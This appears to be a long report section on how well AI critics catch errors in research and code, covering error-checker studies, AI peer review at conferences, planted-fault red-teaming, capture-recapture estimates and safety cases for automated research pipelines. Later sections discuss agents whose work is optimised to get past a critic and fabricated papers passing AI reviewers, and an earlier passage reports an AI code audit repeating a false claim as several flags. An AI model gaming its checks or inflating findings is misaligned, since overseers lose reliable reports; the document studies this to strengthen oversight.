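### Mistakes in published AI papers

The checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged at least one mistake in nearly all of 2,500 published papers. It runs GPT-5 twice. The first pass looks for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number that contradicts a table. The second removes false alarms and marks a mistake as substantive if it could change the paper's results or mislead a reader. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

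To measure precision, the researchers randomly sampled 60 papers with at least one flag marked as substantive and checked all 316 flags by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false, slightly less than one per paper on average. Precision could be higher or lower on papers without a substantive flag, and the people who judged the flags had also built the checker. To measure the detection rate, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors.

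Some false alarms arose because the checker misread the PDF. In one paper, text recognition dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, it misread the indentation of an algorithm and paired an "else" with the wrong "if". A critic inside a pipeline could avoid most of these by reading the paper's source files. Source files would not have prevented the false alarm in a third paper, where the checker flagged the use of Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol, even though the paper defined Z clearly.

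The next table compares how the checker and the human reviewers rated the 263 confirmed mistakes.

| | People: substantive | People: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The checker and the human reviewers agreed on the severity of 86% of the mistakes, mostly because both rated so many as minor. A gate that blocked papers only for flags the checker marked as substantive would ignore 24 of the 86 mistakes (28%) that people considered substantive. In one of them, a paper justified its main objective by moving a logarithm inside an integral, which is not valid in general. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves about severity, so some of the 24 are matters of opinion.

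Across all 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics. If the precision of 83% and the detection rate of 60% held for the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6 ≈ 6.5 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The average number of flags per paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. False alarms alone probably do not explain the increase. Even if every flag from 2021 was correct and 17% of those from 2025 were false, the number of real mistakes found per paper would have risen from 3.8 to 4.9. Longer papers do not fully explain it either, because flags also increased when the checker read only the first ten pages.

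The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the fixes were right. A research agent that applied all 207 automatically would have made 50 wrong fixes, so someone should check the corrected paper again.

### More comments on weaker papers

Another way to test a critic on real papers is to see whether it finds more fault with bad ones. Besides its planted-error tests, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared reviews of strong and weak submissions to two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. The strong papers had many citations, awards or high review scores, and the weak ones had been rejected or had low scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments on the average weak paper and 16 on the average strong one. The weaker paper drew more comments in 83% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The pattern also held for major and moderate comments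 on their own.

This is some evidence that the critic responds to quality, but only weak evidence that its comments are correct. For example, if careless authors write worse papers and also use unusual notation, a critic that wrongly objected to the notation would make more comments on weaker papers. The models may also have recognised some of the famous papers from their training data. Nobody checked whether the 16 comments on each strong paper were true.

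Another problem with counting comments is that a review with a single fatal objection counts as favorable. A laboratory could use the count to decide which papers people should read first, but it should not use it to decide which papers pass.

The same study compared AI comments with those of the conferences' human reviewers. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues with a paper as a whole. The AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and formulas. This suggests that the same systems might be less useful at the question step, where a critic has to judge whether a project is worth doing.

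### Votes from users and a survey of reviewers

Over thirteen weeks, a public version of OpenAIReview running on Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users could like or dislike each comment, and they cast 407 likes and 283 dislikes, or 1.44 likes for every dislike. But they voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments (2.5%).

A language model sorted the disliked comments by the probable reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

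| Probable reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fault was not real | 109 | 39% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22% |
| Trivial nitpick | 49 | 17% |
| Unreasonable request for more detail | 43 | 15% |
| The critic misread the file | 18 | 6% |
| Unclear | 1 | Under 1% |

Only the first and fifth rows are clearly false alarms, and they account for 45% of the dislikes, so dislikes reflect annoyance as much as error. Likes can hide errors, because a user may like a comment that sounds convincing but is wrong.

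Users could also mark a comment as resolved, and they did so for 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked. They apparently also used the button to dismiss unwanted comments, so a resolved comment may not have led to a correction.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review in addition to its human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation, so the critic was purely an adviser. The system examined each paper in five stages, with access to a Python interpreter and web search, then criticised and revised its own review. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 per paper.

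The organisers received 2,009 survey responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Of those who responded about AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points.

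Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. A similar share (46.6%) agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These are volunteers' opinions, with only about one response for every eleven AI reviews. Authors rated the AI reviews more favourably than committee members did, possibly because the reviews could not directly lower their papers' scores. Unlike in *To Err Is Human*, nobody checked a sample of the reviews to confirm which flags were correct.

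Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 planted errors, and it caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The stage that assesses a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted errors of that kind, but the final review included only 45%. Some correct flags were lost when the system combined its findings, so a laboratory should keep the output of each stage.

### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

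Most of the papers in these studies had human authors. At Agents4Science, the October 2025 conference that accepted one of Trehan and Chopra's papers, AI systems were the main authors as well as the reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions on a scale of 1 to 6. Although the three models had the same instructions, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.2.

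A paper advanced if its average score from the AI reviewers was at least 4, so scores of 6, 4 and 2 would have been enough. A human expert who had not seen the AI reviews also reviewed each of the 79 papers that advanced. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7, which is more than half the scale. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results.

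No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good ones the gate rejected. A gate's false alarms can go unnoticed unless someone examines a sample of what it rejected, whereas people can spot an adviser's false alarms because they can still read the work and disagree.

The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference. It found every reference in about 44% of submissions and flagged at least one in the rest. A missing match does not prove a reference is invented, but the result supports checking references in any pipeline with AI authors.

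One of the conference's published code audits contains a clear false alarm. Claude Code wrote Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on BadScientist, the experiment in which AI reviewers judged papers with fabricated data. It rated the submission high-risk, and one of its two critical objections was that the code required four OpenAI models that did not exist: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had released all four by the date of the audit, 14 October 2025, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's reviewers.

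The audit refers to the models available in January 2025, so Claude Code was probably relying on outdated training data. A web search would have settled the question. Instead, the mistake reappeared throughout the report as an inconsistency between the paper and the code, a reason to doubt that anyone could reproduce the results, and a question for the authors. A reader who counted these as separate flags would have thought the evidence was much stronger than it was.

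Other parts of the audit were more useful. They showed that the submission had only a link to an outside repository in place of experimental results, and no code to calculate the paper's statistics. A laboratory that discarded the whole audit because of the false alarm would lose these findings too.

Research agents often work with models and software released after a critic's training data ends, so this type of false alarm could be common. Another audit, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on a system inspired by flocking birds, misstates its own year. Critics should be given the current date and required to look up any model or package before reporting that it does not exist.

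### Correct flags that change nothing

GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, used AI critics on its own research in six areas. One AI system summarised recent studies, and another looked for gaps in GiveWell's analysis. GiveWell prompted the critic to come up with 20 to 30 objections, discard those the report had already addressed, and return the best 15. About 85% of the critiques were either mistaken or unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions.

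This 85% includes objections that were true but unimportant, so it is not the share of flags that were false. The 83% precision in *To Err Is Human* counts any flag that identified a real mistake, however small. Of that study's 316 flags, 86 (27%) identified mistakes that people considered substantive. That is much closer to GiveWell's 15%, although the two organisations had different standards for what matters. A developer who reports only the share of correct flags may therefore mislead readers about how many are worth reading.

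Researchers at GiveWell spent about 75 minutes on the 15 critiques for each programme. Of these, 15% were relevant, which works out to roughly half an hour per relevant critique. The AI did not help filter its own output. It also claimed, without a sound basis, that certain problems could lower cost-effectiveness by specific percentages.

The critic was most useful where GiveWell had not yet read much of the literature. For example, it raised the possibility that untreated partners might reinfect people treated for syphilis, and pointed to relevant studies. It added little on mosquito nets, which GiveWell had already studied thoroughly.

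GiveWell's impression is that newer models do better, with perhaps 30% of critiques relevant, but it has not repeated the test systematically. Its experience applies to the literature step and to the final step of a pipeline, where an objection matters only if it would change a decision.

### Why code reviewers favour precision

AI code reviewers are critics that comment on a proposed change before a programmer merges it into a shared codebase. Their developers have explained which mistakes they chose to avoid. Trębacz writes that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for more precise comments, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. By OpenAI's formula, a comment is worth making if

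P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. With p for the probability that the comment is correct, S for the saving, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, this means

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

If checking takes no time, this is the same threshold rule as before, with S as the time lost to a missed error. Suppose a bug would waste 100 minutes later and a false alarm does 20 minutes of damage. The threshold is 20/120, or 17%, if checking takes no time, and 30/120, or 25%, if it takes ten minutes. With the same ten-minute check, the threshold for a bug that would waste five minutes is above 100%, so the reviewer should not report it even when certain, because a correct report would do more harm than good.

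OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code, using automatic checks designed to catch as many errors as possible, even if they are oversensitive. Trębacz warns against using one verifier for both purposes, partly because a model trained to pass its checks may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make the model's work harder to review.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that look for bugs, test each one to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The system never approves changes and, according to its documentation, *Code Review*, does not block them by default. Users can require stronger evidence for certain findings or limit the number of minor ones. In the version that programmers run on their own computers, raising the effort setting widens coverage but adds doubtful findings. Figma also put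 precision first in its security reviews, raising it from 15% to 80% before working on recall, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

The companies report good results, but their measures are hard to interpret. At OpenAI, programmers changed the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the remaining comments may have been right but not worth acting on, and some changes may have followed mistaken comments. At Anthropic, engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but Anthropic does not report how many findings they rated. Users of OpenAIReview disliked only 1.0% of its comments, but they rated so few that this figure is very weak evidence of its precision.

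OpenAI also found that 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a correction when its Codex agent had written the entire change, compared with 53% when humans had written it. The reviewer may have raised more false alarms on Codex's code, or the people in charge may have been less willing to revise it. This comparison is relevant to research agents because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed Codex's code.

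### Errors that nobody noticed

*The Verification Stack* (2026), from the coding-agent company OpenHands, calculates a review bot's precision and recall from real use. It defines recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. Suppose a change contains ten bugs. The bot finds three, a human finds one, and nobody finds the other six. If all four findings are adopted, the bot's recall by this definition is 75%, although it found only 30% of the bugs.

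The company's measure can also overstate the bot's precision, because it gives a score of 100% to any change on which the bot made no suggestions. If the bot made no suggestions on 60 of 100 changes, and half its suggestions on each of the other 40 were adopted, its average precision would be 80%.

OpenAI's tests with different amounts of computing power have a similar gap. They measured how many known bugs the reviewer could find, but counted a bug as known only if an earlier reviewer had found it and people had confirmed it. A bug that both reviewers overlooked would not count as a miss.

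Later failures can reveal some of these errors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Missing the other two thirds is compatible with the finding that engineers mark very few flags as incorrect, because a critic can be right nearly every time it raises a flag and still miss most of the serious bugs. These bugs had already got past Anthropic's existing checks, so they were probably harder to find than average. The analysis covers only bugs that caused a noticeable incident.

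A missed error in research may never cause an incident that anyone can trace back to it. Other papers may rely on the honesty paper despite its faulty scoring script. Trębacz also warns that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

A laboratory can look for these errors by having people audit a random sample of the work its critic passed. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the critic passed 76, four of which were faulty. An audit of 19 of those 76 would find one faulty project on average, but would have a 31% chance of finding none. The laboratory would need to combine audits from many more projects to estimate the critic's detection rate with much confidence.

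## Red-teaming a critic and what its results can support

Red-teaming a critic means testing it with faults it is likely to miss and using the results to improve it. A laboratory can find out more quickly what its critic misses by planting faults in its own pipeline than by randomly auditing work the critic has passed.

Red-teaming a critic is meant to make "the critic found nothing" usable as evidence that the work is sound, since a weak critic would also find nothing. The red team can be weak too. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes this point about attacks on image classifiers, where finding no weakness may only mean that the attack was poor. A red team therefore has to show that the critic catches faults and that those faults were hard enough to be a real test.

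### How to run the test

1. Choose faults that would change a decision, at every step of the pipeline.
2. Plant them in copies of real projects, and keep a sound copy of each project for comparison.
3. Hide the faults from the critic's developers, and mix the test projects with ordinary work.
4. Count missed errors and false alarms separately for each kind and severity of fault.
5. Repair the critic.
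6. Test it again on faults that nobody has used before.

The case reports are a good source of faults, because agents really made those mistakes. People with different expertise will think of different faults. *Reality Check* (2025), which discusses red-teaming of AI systems in general, recommends testers from diverse backgrounds and describes exercises where members of the public work alongside experts. For the honesty project, a statistician might think of dropped answers, while someone who has trained many models might think of a badly chosen baseline.

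Planting a realistic fault takes more than changing a sentence. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one type of planted error changes "we train on distinct splits with no overlap" to "we train and evaluate on the same split". The altered paper's setup section still describes the distinct splits, so the contradiction reveals the error. To test whether a critic can recognise a real data leak, the red team would have to put the leak in the code, rerun the experiment and have the agent write up the new results. The table shows what this involves for five steps of the honesty project.

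| Step | Planted fault | What else has to change | Sound copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | The notes treat a paper about knowledge as evidence about honesty | The plan relies on the notes | The notes describe the paper correctly |
| Experimental design | The plan has no copy trained on unrelated examples | No results exist for that copy | The plan includes it |
| Code | The scoring script counts every "I don't know" as honest | All scores, tables and claims | The script checks whether the model knew the answer |
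| Runs | The agent reports the best of eight seeds | The draft describes one run, and the logs contain all eight | The draft reports all eight |
| Combination | Ten papers use the same faulty script | The summary treats them as independent | Ten papers use separately written, correct scripts |

A critic that does well on finished papers may still do badly at an earlier step. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) is one of the few tests of a checker at something like the literature step. The researchers extracted information from ten sources by hand and had a language model check it. They then entered wrong publication dates, swapped rows and columns, and inserted unrelated text. The model reported only two of about 60 wrong entries, and it cited page numbers in support of many of the wrong entries it approved. This was one small study with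 a model from 2025 or earlier, but nobody could have predicted the result from tests on finished papers.

Planted faults stop being useful as a test once developers have seen them, because developers can then fit the critic to those faults, perhaps without meaning to, by adding a line to its prompt. Litvak accepts that publishing the 100 planted errors ends their usefulness as a benchmark, and suggests that others repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

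The sound copies measure false alarms and help confirm detections. If a critic flags the same problem in the sound copy, its flag on the faulty copy is no evidence that it detected the fault. After repairing the critic, the laboratory should run the sound copies again, because a change that helps the critic catch more faults may also cause more false alarms.

The red team can check whether the faults it uses are hard enough to catch by including a critic that it knows to be weak, such as an old model with a one-sentence prompt. If the weak critic also catches nearly all of them, the faults were too easy, as they were in Litvak's first set.

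### What a clean result supports

Suppose a critic misses a certain kind of fault with probability m, and its mistakes on different trials are independent. The chance that it catches all n planted faults is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 60 trials without a miss support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a critic's miss rate is below 5%. A claim of "below 1%" needs about 300. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. It also applies to false alarms, so a critic that raises none on 60 sound projects has a false-alarm rate below 5% with the same confidence.

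Each miss raises the number of trials needed.

| Misses in n trials | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Trials needed for "below 5%" | Trials needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/n | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 95 | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 126 | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 210 | 1,050 |

A critic is likely to complete a test without a miss only if its true miss rate is well below the rate being claimed. A critic with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a miss only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for one with a true rate of 0.1%.

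Current critics are far from this on research papers as a whole. In the planted-error experiments, even the best systems missed nearly a fifth of the errors, and sometimes more. Narrow claims are more realistic. In Verma's study, for example, some models caught every legal citation that named the wrong case but missed many that gave the wrong page.

A claim about how well a critic detects one kind of fault needs enough trials of that kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age groups, and it applies to kinds of fault in the same way. If a laboratory spreads 60 trials evenly over eight kinds, each kind gets seven or eight trials. If the critic misses none, this only shows that its miss rate for any one kind is below about a third. Running 60 trials for each of the eight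 kinds at three levels of severity would take 1,440 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Running a critic ten times on each of six faults produces 60 results, but if the critic always gives the same verdict on the same fault, they provide only as much information as six trials, and the upper bound is about 40% instead of 5%. Sixty variations of the scoring-script fault would have a similar problem. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* groups its results by error so that repeated tests of its 145 errors do not count as independent evidence.

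### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Red-teaming measures a critic's performance on planted faults. A laboratory can also estimate how many natural faults remain in real work by comparing two critics. The method comes from biology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many animals in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one critic finds 60 real faults in a set of papers and another finds 50, of which 40 are the same. The second critic found 40 of the first one's 60, so its detection rate is about two thirds. If it found two thirds of all faults, and that came to 50, there must be 75:

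estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Together, the critics found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different faults, so about five of the estimated 75 remain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, also gives a total of about 75, with a 95% range of 69 to 81. Even if all the assumptions hold, anywhere from zero to about eleven faults could therefore remain.

The most important assumption is that the critics miss faults independently of each other. If they tend to miss the same faults, the estimate is too low. The same counts of 60, 50 and 40 could come from very different totals.

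| True number of faults | Faults that neither critic found | Correlation between the critics |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 0 |
| 82 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.41 |
| 130 | 60 | 0.54 |

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for critics in astrophysics, so the true number of remaining faults could easily be several times the estimate. The correlation may be even higher between two leading models, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers, than in its main panel. In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. The overlap between critics' findings also cannot reveal faults that they all miss.

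The estimate can also be too high. If one critic reads only the code and the other reads only the draft, they will find few of the same faults, even if each finds most of those it could see. False alarms also raise the estimate, because a false flag from one critic adds to its count but seldom to the overlap. Someone therefore has to verify the flags before calculating the estimate.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to decide whether to inspect a document again. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested it on real inspections of requirements documents in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. The estimates were generally too low and rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

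A laboratory could try to correct the estimate by measuring how far it falls short on planted faults, whose true number is known. The evidence for such corrections is mixed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that a correction based on past experience improved the estimate. Briand and colleagues tried to calibrate their models with errors from earlier inspections but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed.

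The two-critic estimate is most useful as a warning, because a high estimate of remaining faults gives a laboratory good reason to check again, while a low one is weak evidence that few remain. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found in simulations that using Chapman's version of the estimate to decide whether to repeat an inspection led to better decisions than never repeating one. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the same version to compare two automatic classifiers, which flagged 49 and 56 markets, 30 of them in common. The formula gives a total of 91 markets, but the study treats this as a sign of how much its classifiers miss, because dependence between them would make the total too low.

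### Red-teaming a whole research programme

A critic that checks papers one at a time may miss faults in how their results fit together. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that covers these faults. A red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with the help of AI agents. The test would produce a catalogue of undetected errors, with the kind and severity of each, and a comparison of review processes.

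This would test the combination step, which has hardly been measured, but it would need many papers. Ten papers that share one false assumption count as a single trial of whether the reviewers notice it. To support a claim that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of such faults, they would have to check 60 collections of ten, or 600 papers, without a miss. Errors that an agent hides on instruction may be harder or easier to find than those it makes by accident, so the test should include both.

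Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can make good predictions about correlated events. This would show whether a critic at the combination step can tell ten independent results from ten that share a weakness. They present both ideas as future research and report no results.

### Why the checks need their own safety case

Anyone who cites red-teaming results as a reason to trust the pipeline must explain why they support that trust. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 post from the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases team, argues that this explanation needs as much care as the case for any safety method that people design themselves.

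The post compares three ways of using AI to make AI systems safe. In the first, people design the safety method and AI systems fill in the details. In the second, an AI system invents the method and people judge it only by test results. In the third, people also check the AI's reasoning. People who judge a method only by tests are relying on the whole arrangement of agents, research environment and tests, which is itself a safety method designed by people (the "collapse" of the title). They still have to show that the evaluation would catch an unsafe model or training method if the pipeline produced one.

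One reader commented, more simply, that evidence about a process comes either from examining its design or from observing its output, and that anyone who relies on observations still needs an argument that the observations would have looked different if the process were unsafe.

A critic's 300 clean trials support a claim about the pipeline only if the trials resembled the pipeline's real work. The post mentions several ways such an argument could fail. For example, each step of a project could look safe when the whole is not, so eight critics could each approve their own step of a flawed project. People could also be consistently wrong about a question, and then rephrasing it would not help.

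The post also recommends asking whether a simpler scheme would be enough. If red-teaming shows that a critic is reliable only when it compares the draft's numbers with the logs, a short program might do the same job and be easier to analyse.

### From a tested critic to a trusted pipeline

Suppose a red team has shown with 95% confidence that a critic misses fewer than 5% of faults. Suppose also that the critic wrongly rejects 10% of sound projects, and that 20% of all projects are faulty. Out of 1,000 projects, the critic passes 720 of the 800 sound ones and at most 10 of the 200 faulty ones. So at most 1.4% of the projects that pass are faulty, compared with 20% before the check.

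This would be a useful degree of trust, but it depends on several assumptions:

1. The planted faults match the pipeline's own faults in kind, severity and difficulty.
2. The trials were independent, and there were enough of them.
3. The critic and the research agents are the same as in the test, with the same instructions and access to records.
4. The agents have not learned to get past the critic, and they get no more attempts than they had in the test.
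5. The laboratory has a reasonable estimate of the base rate. If half of all projects were faulty, up to 5.3% of passed projects would be faulty.
6. Somebody acts on the flags, and the repairs do not introduce new faults.
7. Someone checks separately for assumptions that several projects share.
8. Each test has a right answer that the red team knows.

Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion applies only to single projects. If faults were independent, a safety assessment that relied on ten passed results would still have up to a 13% chance of including at least one faulty result.

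### Faults the testers did not imagine

A red team can only plant faults it has thought of, so the 3/n bound applies only to those kinds of fault. Suppose one fault in ten is of a kind the test didn't include, and the critic misses all of these. In the example above, up to 29 faulty projects would then pass, rather than the 10 implied by the test, and faulty work could make up 3.9% of passed projects.

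The best reply is to have people audit a random sample of passed work, because the sample includes natural faults of every kind. If 300 audits find nothing, the rule of three puts the share of faulty projects below 1%, as long as the auditors would have noticed every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a drug trial reports no side effects: how thorough was the search, and how many patients took part? Auditors are not perfectly thorough either. According to a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, inspections find only 57% of defects in software code and design documents on average. If the auditors did no better than that, the bound would rise from 1% to

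3 / (300 × 0.57) ≈ 1.8%.

Audits are also slow. At one day per project, 300 audits would take one person more than a working year. If auditors overlook the same kinds of fault as the people who chose the planted faults, the audits will not reveal them. The next red-team test should include any new faults found by audits or through later failures.

### Work optimised against the critic

Unlike red-team faults, an agent's work may come from a process that selects for getting past the critic. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a checking system is more likely to be exploited if it provides the training signal for the system it checks, or if that system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the checked system is being trained for something largely unrelated to the check.

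Letting agents resubmit rejected work favors faults the critic misses, so a red-team test should allow as many attempts as the real pipeline does. If the agents were trained on the critic's verdicts, the test should use faults from work they produced after that training.

*Automation collapse* anticipates the objection that an agent exerts too little pressure to undermine the tests. That may be true, but the safety case then needs an explanation of why the pressure is small enough. Limiting the agents' attempts and withholding a separate critic's verdicts from them would both support this explanation.

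*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fabricated papers passed AI reviewers at rates of up to 82%, so good results on ordinary errors do not carry over to deliberate deception.

### Agents that change after the test

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of agents, so a critic tested on one agent's work would soon be checking the work of its successor, which may make different mistakes. The critic can also change, sometimes without the laboratory noticing. Litvak points out that several model names in the benchmark are aliases, so providers can update the underlying model without changing the name.

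*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. If a laboratory upgrades both its agent and its critic to more capable models, each may make fewer mistakes, but the critic could miss a larger share of the mistakes the agent still makes.

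One solution is to repeat the test whenever either model changes. At Skepthical's price of $2.41 per paper, running the critic for 300 trials costs about $720. Most of the cost comes from planting 300 new faults and confirming that they are real, especially if each one requires new experiments. A laboratory could run a smaller test first and audit more of the work the critic passes until the full results are available. It should also collect mistakes that the new agent makes on its own, since planted faults based on the old agent's mistakes may no longer be representative.

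Retesting may still come too late if the mistake it would reveal has already led to the release of a dangerous model.

### Judgements with no known answer

A red team needs to know the right answer to score a critic. It doesn't have one for some judgements, such as whether factual questions are a good measure of honesty.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is questions that an expert can answer easily but a non-expert cannot. The expert's answers are treated as the truth, and the test shows whether a critic helps the non-expert reach them. The other is finished research too recent to be in the models' training data. A critic could judge the project's plan without seeing the results, and the red team could then compare the critic's objections with what happened.

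Both would test judgement better than a changed number in an abstract does. But all of these questions have answers that somebody could find, and the hardest questions in a safety assessment may have none. A laboratory that relies on a critic's judgement on such questions should list the reliability of that judgement as a separate assumption in its safety case, because trials on answerable questions can't establish it, however many the critic passes.
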